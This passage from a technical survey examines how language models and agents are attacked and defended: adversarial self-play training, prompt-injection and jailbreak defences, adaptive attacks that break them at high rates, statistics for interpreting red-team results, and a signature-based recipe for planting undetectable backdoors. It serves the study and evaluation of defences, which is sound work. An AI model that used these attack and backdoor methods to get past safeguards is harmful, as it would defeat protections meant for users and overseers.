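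Repeated rounds of attack and defence made attacks on a heavily searching defender harder to find, though the ninth attacker's results show that they did not eliminate them. The newly trained attacker's progress levelled off at a 4% win rate against 4,096 visits, and another new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly extended its success against the undefended KataGo from weak search to strong search. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning against the patched KataGo took more compute for each percentage point of win rate, and thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much compute to be practical.

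Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with 282 for the defenders. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to train varied attackers. They also suggest policy-space response oracles, a version of the double oracle method that uses learned strategies instead of exact best responses. Keeping a varied population would help against forgetting, but a learned response can still get stuck.

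A particular weakness of the nine-round loop was that its attackers varied too little. Each attacker started from the previous one, and all of them used some form of the cyclic attack. A human would answer every variant the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. The defender learned to handle each variant without learning that general rule.

### Language models that train against a learning attacker

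Most safety training for language models uses a fixed set of attacks. In 2025 and 2026, several groups also trained the attacker. Unlike a game of Go, an attack on a language model has no fixed rule for deciding who won, so another model usually judges whether the attack succeeded. Any guarantee therefore depends on how accurate that judge is.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender, which then answers it. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the judge rates the defender's answer to every prompt as safe. They assume that a bare refusal scores 0 and that unsafe answers score below 0. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If any prompt led to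 a negative score, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's score below 0, which contradicts the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

The finished models were tested against three existing attack programs. Against a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly revises a single request, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. The training game consisted of a single request and a single answer, so it did not cover multi-turn attacks like X-Teaming. The main experiments did not include a new attacker model trained against the finished defender.

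Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained the attacker and defender as separate models. They dropped the zero-sum reward because it lets an attacker win just by making the defender produce gibberish. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which uses the model's gradients to construct unreadable strings, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The attacker used in training wrote only readable text, and Paulus and colleagues say their defence focuses on such attacks.

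They also measured how much the learning attacker helped. After training against an attacker that learned only the required format, the defender fell to 16.6% of the attacks in one standard collection, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept improving. On another collection the difference was small, 5.1% against 4.7%. Their main experiments likewise used established attack methods and the attacker from the training game, not a new attacker trained against the final defender.

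Developers run similar loops on products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker used against a browsing agent that reads web pages and emails and acts on the user's behalf. The attacker proposes an injection, gets a simulation of how the agent would respond, and revises the injection. It also has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it found and released it to all users, but did not publish success rates or a test with a new attacker. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

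Later projects widened the attacker's role. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) let the attacker write the user's request, the agent's tool descriptions and the data the tools return, across six categories of attack. Its main safety evaluation used four existing benchmarks.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test that Tseng and colleagues ran in Go. They trained an attacker and a tool-using agent together, and mixed in frozen earlier versions of both, much as a double oracle method keeps its lists. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 41.3% of cases against the untrained agent and 25.8% after joint training. They then had stronger models carry out tasks under attack, kept the safe and successful runs, and fine-tuned the agent to imitate those runs, after which the attacker's success rate fell to 0.2%.

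The researchers then froze the agent and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59% of the runs that reached an injection point. This defence held up much better than any in the Go experiments, but the attacker started from a version that had trained alongside the agent, and both were built on the same base model. When four saved attackers had two tries each, at least one try succeeded in 4.97% of cases.

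Zhang and colleagues' results on other benchmarks suggest that the protection extends unevenly. On InjecAgent, a set of ready-made injections, imitating the stronger models reduced the attack success rate at the harder setting from 17.4% to 2.0%. On AgentLAB, where a different model, GPT-5.4, adapts its injections as it goes, the rate fell only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the attacker's origin may not explain the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers built on other models could find weaknesses that theirs missed.

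## Do language models trained against known attacks resist new ones?

The attackers in those training games keep learning as the defender improves. Most developers instead train their models on known attacks, or on examples of the output they want to prevent, and hope the protection extends to new attacks. It often extends to other published attacks, but it has mostly failed against people and programs that adapt their attacks to the defence.

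### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection it is a third party who controls something the model reads, such as a web page.

A defence against injections can reject instructions based on their source, because text on a web page has no authority to instruct the model. This doesn't work for jailbreaks, which come from users who are allowed to give instructions, so the defence has to judge the request itself.

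*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) sets out a typical threat model for injections. The attacker can add or change text in the untrusted data but can't change the messages from the user or the developer. The attacker also knows the user's request and the model's input format. An attack succeeds if the model does what the attacker wanted, even if it also finishes the user's task.

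### Training on attack prompts

Refusal training pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer, then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Developers can also add attack text to the requests. The R2D2 method, for example, adds unreadable suffixes newly generated by GCG.

Training a model against one family of attacks can leave it with little protection against others. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared an R2D2 model, which was trained against GCG attacks, with an ordinary refusal-trained model of the same size. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to the R2D2 model and 88.7% of requests to the other. PAIR, which writes readable prompts, succeeded on 59.9% and 69.5%. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in their other training.

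For prompt injections, a defence called StruQ gave untrusted data its own message type and trained the model to follow only instructions that arrive outside it. Its successor SecAlign builds training examples by taking an instruction with some data and inserting a second, unrelated instruction into the data. The good answer y₊ carries out the original instruction, and the bad answer y₋ carries out the inserted one. Training then minimises

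−log σ( β log[π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model prefers the good answer more strongly than it did before training.

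SecAlign always put the simulated injection at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that a model with 70 billion parameters learned from this to ignore whichever instruction came last. When that was the user's own request, the model sometimes returned nothing. It completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email. Moving about half of the injections to the start of the data raised this to 84.5%.

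Meta-SecAlign, an improved version of SecAlign, also takes its training answers from the model itself. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's ready-made injections from 14.7% to 1.9%, although the training data contained no agent tasks. It protected less well against GCG, which succeeded in 47.1% of cases when it used the defended model's own gradients, compared with 98.1% for the undefended model.

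### Training on internal states

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as an alternative to training on attacks. However an attacker words a request, they argued, the model must pass through certain internal states to write the harmful answer, so a developer can target those states directly. Training uses harmful answers x, often without the requests that led to them, and harmless text z, such as ordinary conversations. Let h be the original model's internal representation of a text and h′ the new model's. The loss is

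c₁ × max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x))) + c₂ × ‖h(z) − h′(z)‖

The cosine measures how closely two representations point in the same direction. The first term reaches zero when the new representation of harmful text is at right angles to the old one, and the second keeps the representation of harmless text where it was. During training, c₁ falls by half while c₂ rises from zero to the same value. If an attack gets the finished model to start a harmful answer, the altered representations should disrupt the rest of the answer.

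On Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack from 38.1% to 3.8%. None of the attacks had appeared in training. Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic", so a reader would take the claim to cover every attacker who wants harmful output.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported an attack with a 100% success rate. The attack changed the lists of numbers that represent the input words, and the changed lists needn't correspond to any real words. Zou and colleagues had measured a 9.6% success rate for an attack of this kind on Llama-3-8B, so their test had missed most of what such an attacker can do. They also considered it unrealistic for an attacker to have this much access to the model, and Schwinn accepted that the result might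 not carry over to more realistic attackers.

Latent adversarial training uses the min-max idea from image classifiers but moves the attacker inside the network. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into internal activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. The attacker adds a change δ to the activations and the developer adjusts the weights θ:

- Attacker: choose δ, with length at most ε, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)
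- Developer: choose θ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

L is the loss, which is small when the model is likely to give the named answer. The hope is that jailbreaks with very different wording have similar effects on the activations, so one δ can stand in for many of them. The idea goes back at least to 2019, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) credits posts by the researchers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn.

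Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the activations at four layers, using projected gradient descent to find the change. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings for a later implementation, with 16 search steps and a maximum length of 6 for the change.

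In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, refusal training alone reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, but PAIR's rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. When they also trained the model against latent attacks and similar changes to its input embeddings, GCG's rate fell to 0.9% and PAIR's to 3.3%. The most successful of the six attacks they tried, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, then worked 6.8% of the time. The true rates may be lower, because their automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes.

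Some jailbreaks written by hand still worked. The training covers changes to the activations only up to length ε, and a text attack may cause larger ones.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, including circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Against each defence, they used the attacks they thought most likely to work, chosen from four families that differ in how much the attacker can see.

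| Attack family | How it works | What the attacker sees | Defences attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG replaces parts of a string where the gradients suggest it will help | The model's weights and gradients | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A model proposes an attack, reads the result and a score, and tries again; training reinforces what worked | Outputs, the description of the defence in its paper, and a score based partly on the probability of the wanted answer | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
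| Search | A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries | Outputs and, for filters, the filter's decision and confidence | Meta-SecAlign, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and four filters |
| Human | More than 500 people compete for $20,000 in prizes | The agent's reasoning and actions, but not whether a defence is present | The same eight as for search |

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against circuit breakers on 100% of the requests it tried from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Unlike Schwinn's attack, it sent only text, but its score used the model's output probabilities, which users of a commercial service may not be able to see. The same family of attack succeeded in every case against StruQ and in 98% of cases against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt. GCG reached 96% against RPO. Data Sentinel, which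 flags data that stops a model from repeating a secret key, also failed in every case.

Ready-made attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 2% of the time in tests reported by its developers, Chen and colleagues, but attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. The developers now acknowledge that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

The next table gives Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo results for three underlying models. Gemini-2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini are commercial models from Google and OpenAI, and Meta-SecAlign is the 70-billion-parameter model described above.

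| Added defence | Ready-made attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, Meta-SecAlign | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 95% | 72% |
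| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 64% | 39% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 84% | 58% |

PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, still let through 71% of attacks on Gemini and nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. The ready-made attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search attack reached a 75% success rate. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise that figure, but they did not test this.

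On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the human competitors and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the humans, taken together, in 100%. This comparison favours the humans, since one success by anyone counted and up to about 500 people tried each combination, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

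Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defences by these rates, because they mostly tested each defence on its original benchmark. They also gave attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of expense. Real attackers with less money or less feedback would succeed less often.

They draw a parallel with image classifiers, which have become meaningfully robust only when training included a search for new attacks. Latent adversarial training includes such a search, but it was not among the twelve defences.

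### Newer defences that report wider protection

Some developers still report broad protection from very little training. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, adjust a model's attention heads, the components that decide which parts of the text to draw on at each point. The method leaves the model's weights alone. It picks 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by

exp(λ tanh(s))

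where s is a score that the method computes from the head's own input and λ is log 5. The factor therefore lies between one-fifth and five. Training chooses the heads and the scoring rule together, so that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones as before.

In one experiment, Obidov and colleagues trained models on just 15 plain harmful requests, with no attack text, and 15 harmless ones. They tested five models on nine types of harmful prompt, eight of which were absent from training. The defended models rejected 96.44% of these prompts on average, compared with about 71% for the undefended models, a large gain of about 25 percentage points. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose from 8.6% to 10.3%.

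Those results came from a fixed set of 2,115 prompts. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models. The average rejection rate dropped to 85.23%, still above the roughly 59% for undefended models. The defence was weakest on DeepSeek-7B, where GCG succeeded 28.5% of the time.

AttentionSwitch's results against GCG and PAIR are good evidence that some protection extends beyond the trained class of attacks. They don't yet show that it resists an adaptive attacker in Nasr and colleagues' sense, because GCG and PAIR are general-purpose attacks that weren't designed to get around the scaling of attention heads. Circuit breakers had equally impressive results against unseen attacks in 2024, including GCG and PAIR, before the reinforcement-learning attack broke them completely. AttentionSwitch may do better, but we can't tell from the published tests.

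Standards of testing still vary widely. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses an attacker model that reads each reply and revises its prompt, because fixed prompts don't adjust to the defence. In the same month, Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested four defences on 20 fixed prompts per model. A reminder to refuse harmful requests lowered the attack success rate on one model from 50% to 10%. Niloy and Rahaman call this result provisional, partly because their automatic judge counted dozens of refusals containing curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

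### Filters in deployed systems

Companies rarely rely on the model alone. They can add separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs, and sometimes probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, built for Google's models, that are meant to withstand many-shot jailbreaks. These attacks fill a long prompt with hundreds of harmful examples, and they matter because such prompts look very different from ordinary ones.

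Nasr and colleagues tested one proprietary filter, Google Cloud's Model Armor. With it in place, the search attack's success rate ranged from 56% to 90%, depending on the underlying model. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office text. A filter that checks such text out of context can't block it without also blocking a lot of legitimate email.

Putting a filter in front of the model helps somewhat. Search attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign alone, 82% with Model Armor in front of it, and 64% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, because an attacker can search for text that gets past both the filter and the model.

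The built-in protection of commercial models also varies with the kind of task. In tests by Chen and colleagues with ready-made injections, GPT-5 followed 0.2% of the injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, but 52.6% of those in SEP, where the model answers questions about a text and uses no tools. Gemini 3 Pro followed 2.3% and 74.6%. A company that tested only agents could therefore overestimate how well a model resists injections in other tasks.

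Some safeguards do not depend on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker program that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, learning from each failure. The program eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each response before delivery, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works when a program can recognise the forbidden output, such as a stored password. Dangerous advice is much harder to catch this way because it can take many forms.

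System designers can also limit what untrusted text can affect. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates permission to act from anything the model reads, and proves that injected text can't grant that permission. Adaptive attackers, including one with inside knowledge, failed in all 12 attempts to authorise an action. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because such defences would block their attack by design in most scenarios. They add that these defences suit only a limited set of tasks, since an agent often has to read something before deciding what to do.

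### A certificate for text filters

A filter can also come with a proof, if the class of attackers is narrow enough. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a procedure called erase-and-check for attackers who append a string to a harmful request. It works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
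2. Remove the last token and run the filter again, then remove the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P. If the filter flags P by itself, the procedure must reject P + α, whatever α contains. For a filter with some randomness, the same argument gives

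Pr(erase-and-check rejects P + α) ≥ Pr(filter flags P), for every α of at most d tokens.

Kumar and colleagues could therefore obtain a guaranteed detection rate without running any attacks, by measuring the filter on plain harmful requests. Llama 2 flagged 92% of these, and a small trained classifier flagged all 120 in the test set. When the small classifier checked only the full prompt, as an ordinary filter does, GCG reduced its detection rate to zero with 12 added tokens.

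The guarantee covers only attacks of up to d tokens. If d is 20 and the suffix has 21 tokens, every version that the filter checks still contains at least one token of the attack, and the proof no longer applies. Raising d adds little computation for suffixes, since each extra token needs one more check. It adds far more if the attacker may scatter tokens through the prompt, because the procedure must then try erasing every combination of up to d tokens. With the small classifier, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two tokens and 28 seconds for six. More checks also increase the chance of rejecting a harmless prompt.

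No value of d extends the guarantee to attackers who reword the request, as PAIR does, because removing tokens from the new wording may not restore the original. Certificates for images have the same kind of limit.

### Protection without a guarantee

Many developers would reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, and Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They recommend filters as a limited part of a broader defence, since filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In their data, successful attacks also took more queries when defences were in place. The median was 14 queries against the undefended Llama model on which Meta-SecAlign is based, 37 against Meta-SecAlign and 93 against Meta-SecAlign behind PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches.

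The human competition gives a rough estimate of how much a defence can help. On one task with Gemini-2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If each submission succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would need about 6 attempts for an even chance of success without MELON and about 173 with it. But the benefit depended on the model. With GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, 1.9% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 2.4% with it.

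Whether 173 attempts is a serious obstacle depends on how hard each attempt is for the attacker to make. It could be serious if the service bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, but it would hardly slow a program that can query the system freely. For the same reason, red-teamers sometimes measure the hours needed to break a system. The attacker may also have to do this work only once, since Kumar and colleagues point out that a single GCG suffix can work for several harmful requests and on several models.

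## What follows when red-teamers find no failure?

Developers often have red-teamers attack a model before its release, and sometimes the red-teamers find no failures. If the test inputs were a random sample of what the model will face after release, this result gives an upper bound on its failure rate. That bound doesn't apply to attackers who search for inputs that make the model fail.

### Zero failures in a random sample

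Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that n independent random inputs produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who saw no failure can reject, with 95% confidence, every p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%.

A failure rate of 0.1% gives little protection against an attacker who can try often. In 10,000 independent random tries, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. The true rate may be far lower. At one failure in a million inputs, the same attacker would succeed only 1% of the time, and 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with either rate. To show that 10,000 random tries have at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 584,000 tests without a failure.

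All of this assumes that the attacker draws inputs from the same source as the testers. Kumar and colleagues' small filter flagged all 120 plain harmful requests, so by the rule of three it misses at most about 2.5% of them. Yet GCG got past it every time. Both results can be true because GCG searches for the rare requests that the filter misses instead of picking requests at random, and it needs only a few of them to exist.

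Testers could in principle estimate how many future attackers would succeed by sampling attackers instead of inputs, but nobody has a list of future attackers to sample from, and the most skilled ones may not apply to be red-teamers. If 60 red-teamers were random draws from the same population as future attackers and all of them failed, testers could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of future attackers would succeed.

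### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may still want to know how a model that passed a test of a thousand queries will behave on millions. Some failure rates change predictably with scale, which makes extrapolation possible.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models thousands of randomly altered copies of harmful requests. With 10,000 copies per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. If A(k) is the share of requests that succeed within k tries, −log A(k) fell roughly as a power of k, so they could use results from a small number of tries to predict results from many more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* For any one request, the chance that all k tries fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. But success rates per try vary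 widely between requests, and requests with tiny rates usually take a very large number of tries to succeed, so the average chance of failure across requests falls much more slowly.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from one set of queries to a larger one. They start from the fact that a query the model refused may still have a small chance of working. They call this chance its elicitation probability, and estimate it from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many answers. The forecast then takes three steps:

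1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, according to which the largest values in many kinds of data approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, the line means that

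−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

for some constants C and k. As an invented example, say that the best query in a hundred works once in 10,000 tries, and the best in a thousand works once in 1,000. Then −log Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75 for each tenfold increase in n. Two more such steps bring it to 3.9, so the best query in 100,000 should work about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, but some errors were much larger, and the average was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful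 answer, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. When the researchers sampled full answers from one model, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would work more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. A real attacker can break both assumptions. Jones and colleagues state them, and hope that past queries represent future ones for many kinds of risk. That seems reasonable for accidental failures among ordinary users. But an attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal draws queries from a distribution that changes as they learn, while the forecast extrapolates from a line fitted to the ten best test queries, which came from a different distribution.

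### What more attempts reveal

Whether a test finds any failure can depend on how many attempts the tester allows. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three commercial models attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to reveal a password. The attacker could make up to 15 attempts and read the defender's reply to each one. The defender started afresh every time.

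On the first attempt, the attack success rate was 0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 attempts, it rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and it was still rising at the last attempt. In their abstract for the ICML conference, Jain and colleagues report a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

An increase of this size doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned anything, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence. Some attackers could see their earlier attempts and others couldn't, and both kinds had 15 attempts per battle. The attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none. A tester who had run only attackers without this memory would have reported 36 battles without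 a failure.

For a given defender, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single one, though in three times as many battles. When Jain and colleagues replayed winning attacks, 67% of the replays succeeded against the model originally beaten, but only 12% succeeded against a different model. A developer who tests a new model on attacks that beat older ones should therefore expect few failures, even if the new model is no harder to break.

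An average can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of the three, but it gave away a secret in 9 of its 15 battles in one scenario. Each pair of models fought only five battles per scenario, so even if the attacker lost all five, the 95% upper bound on its success rate there would be 45%.

Human attackers also adapt. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,000 attacks from an online game in which members of the public try to get past a model's defences. Their threat model covers a series of interactions rather than a single prompt, and treats attackers separately from ordinary users. The measures they found effective include defences that adapt to the attacker.

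### Measuring the time to a failure

Because a determined search so often finds a failure, some testers measure how long the search takes. An early example is *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a project by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The researchers had a language model continue passages of fiction and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They chose this task as a harmless stand-in for settings where a single failure would be catastrophic.

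On ordinary passages, the first version of the classifier reduced the share of injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest rate the team could measure. But contractors trying to fool it needed only 20 minutes on average to find a failure, and only 13 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team then trained the classifier on the failures the contractors and the tool had produced. Afterwards, finding a failure took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it, and the results on ordinary passages did not get worse.

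Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure with the methods used in training, but they still needed less than an hour. Redwood later added a note to its first public account of the project, saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, now makes similar measurements on commercial systems. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they tested. For one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on its safeguards against biological misuse. For another, released six months later, doing the same took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

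A model that takes hours to jailbreak for one kind of misuse may take minutes for another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. Newer or more capable models don't necessarily take longer to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), and attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

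In a more recent test, the institute's staff took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

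A search that finds no break puts a lower bound on the average time needed to find one, just as a clean sample puts an upper bound on p. If breaks came at random at a steady rate, 300 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of less than 100 hours per break. This bound would hold only for teams with the same skills, tools and access. Tools alone can matter a lot. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four of the institute's experts turned to a custom algorithm after a chatbot had refused their ordinary requests. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group succeeded where an automated search had failed.

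### When one search finds nothing and another does

A leaderboard from the research organisation FAR.AI shows how the search method affects the result. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak building blocks, which combine into more than 10⁸ attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. The costs for the two models that withstood the attacks come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

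| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of randomly chosen combinations worked, compared with 46% of those chosen by experts. The experts hadn't tailored their choices to any particular model, so an attacker who targeted one model might do better.

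The zeros are evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to break, since the same attacks often worked on the other two models. But if the 1,000 combinations were an even sample, then by the rule of three up to 0.3% of the pool, or about 300,000 combinations, could still be universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues therefore present their cost figure as a lower bound for an attacker who follows their method. They also left out every attack that revises itself in response to the model's answers.

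Adaptive attacks may matter most for well-defended models. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), they accounted for most of the remaining failures, while the models resisted nearly all attempts to disguise a request with a fixed trick.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations searched for jailbreaks and found none that met the company's criteria for severity. They used a special interface that showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. That search could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of it used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The jailbreaks it found may have been less serious than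 those the outside groups were looking for, but they show that the groups' results did not rule out further failures.

The outside groups had less access than OpenAI, but most real attackers have even less, so the groups' result is still useful evidence about attackers who use the public product. It would be weaker evidence about someone who had stolen the safeguard policies. OpenAI similarly says that observing zero failures in its tests of whether the model stays within its permissions does not establish reliability in other settings.

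### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

A better search could have found the failures described so far. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have failures that no efficient tester can find (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022). Their attacker is whoever trains the model, such as a company that a bank hires to build a classifier for loan applications.

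The simplest version uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check one. The dishonest company builds the backdoor as follows:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier h.
2. It adds a check that treats some of the small details of an input as a message and others as a signature on that message.
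3. If the signature is valid, the new classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as h.

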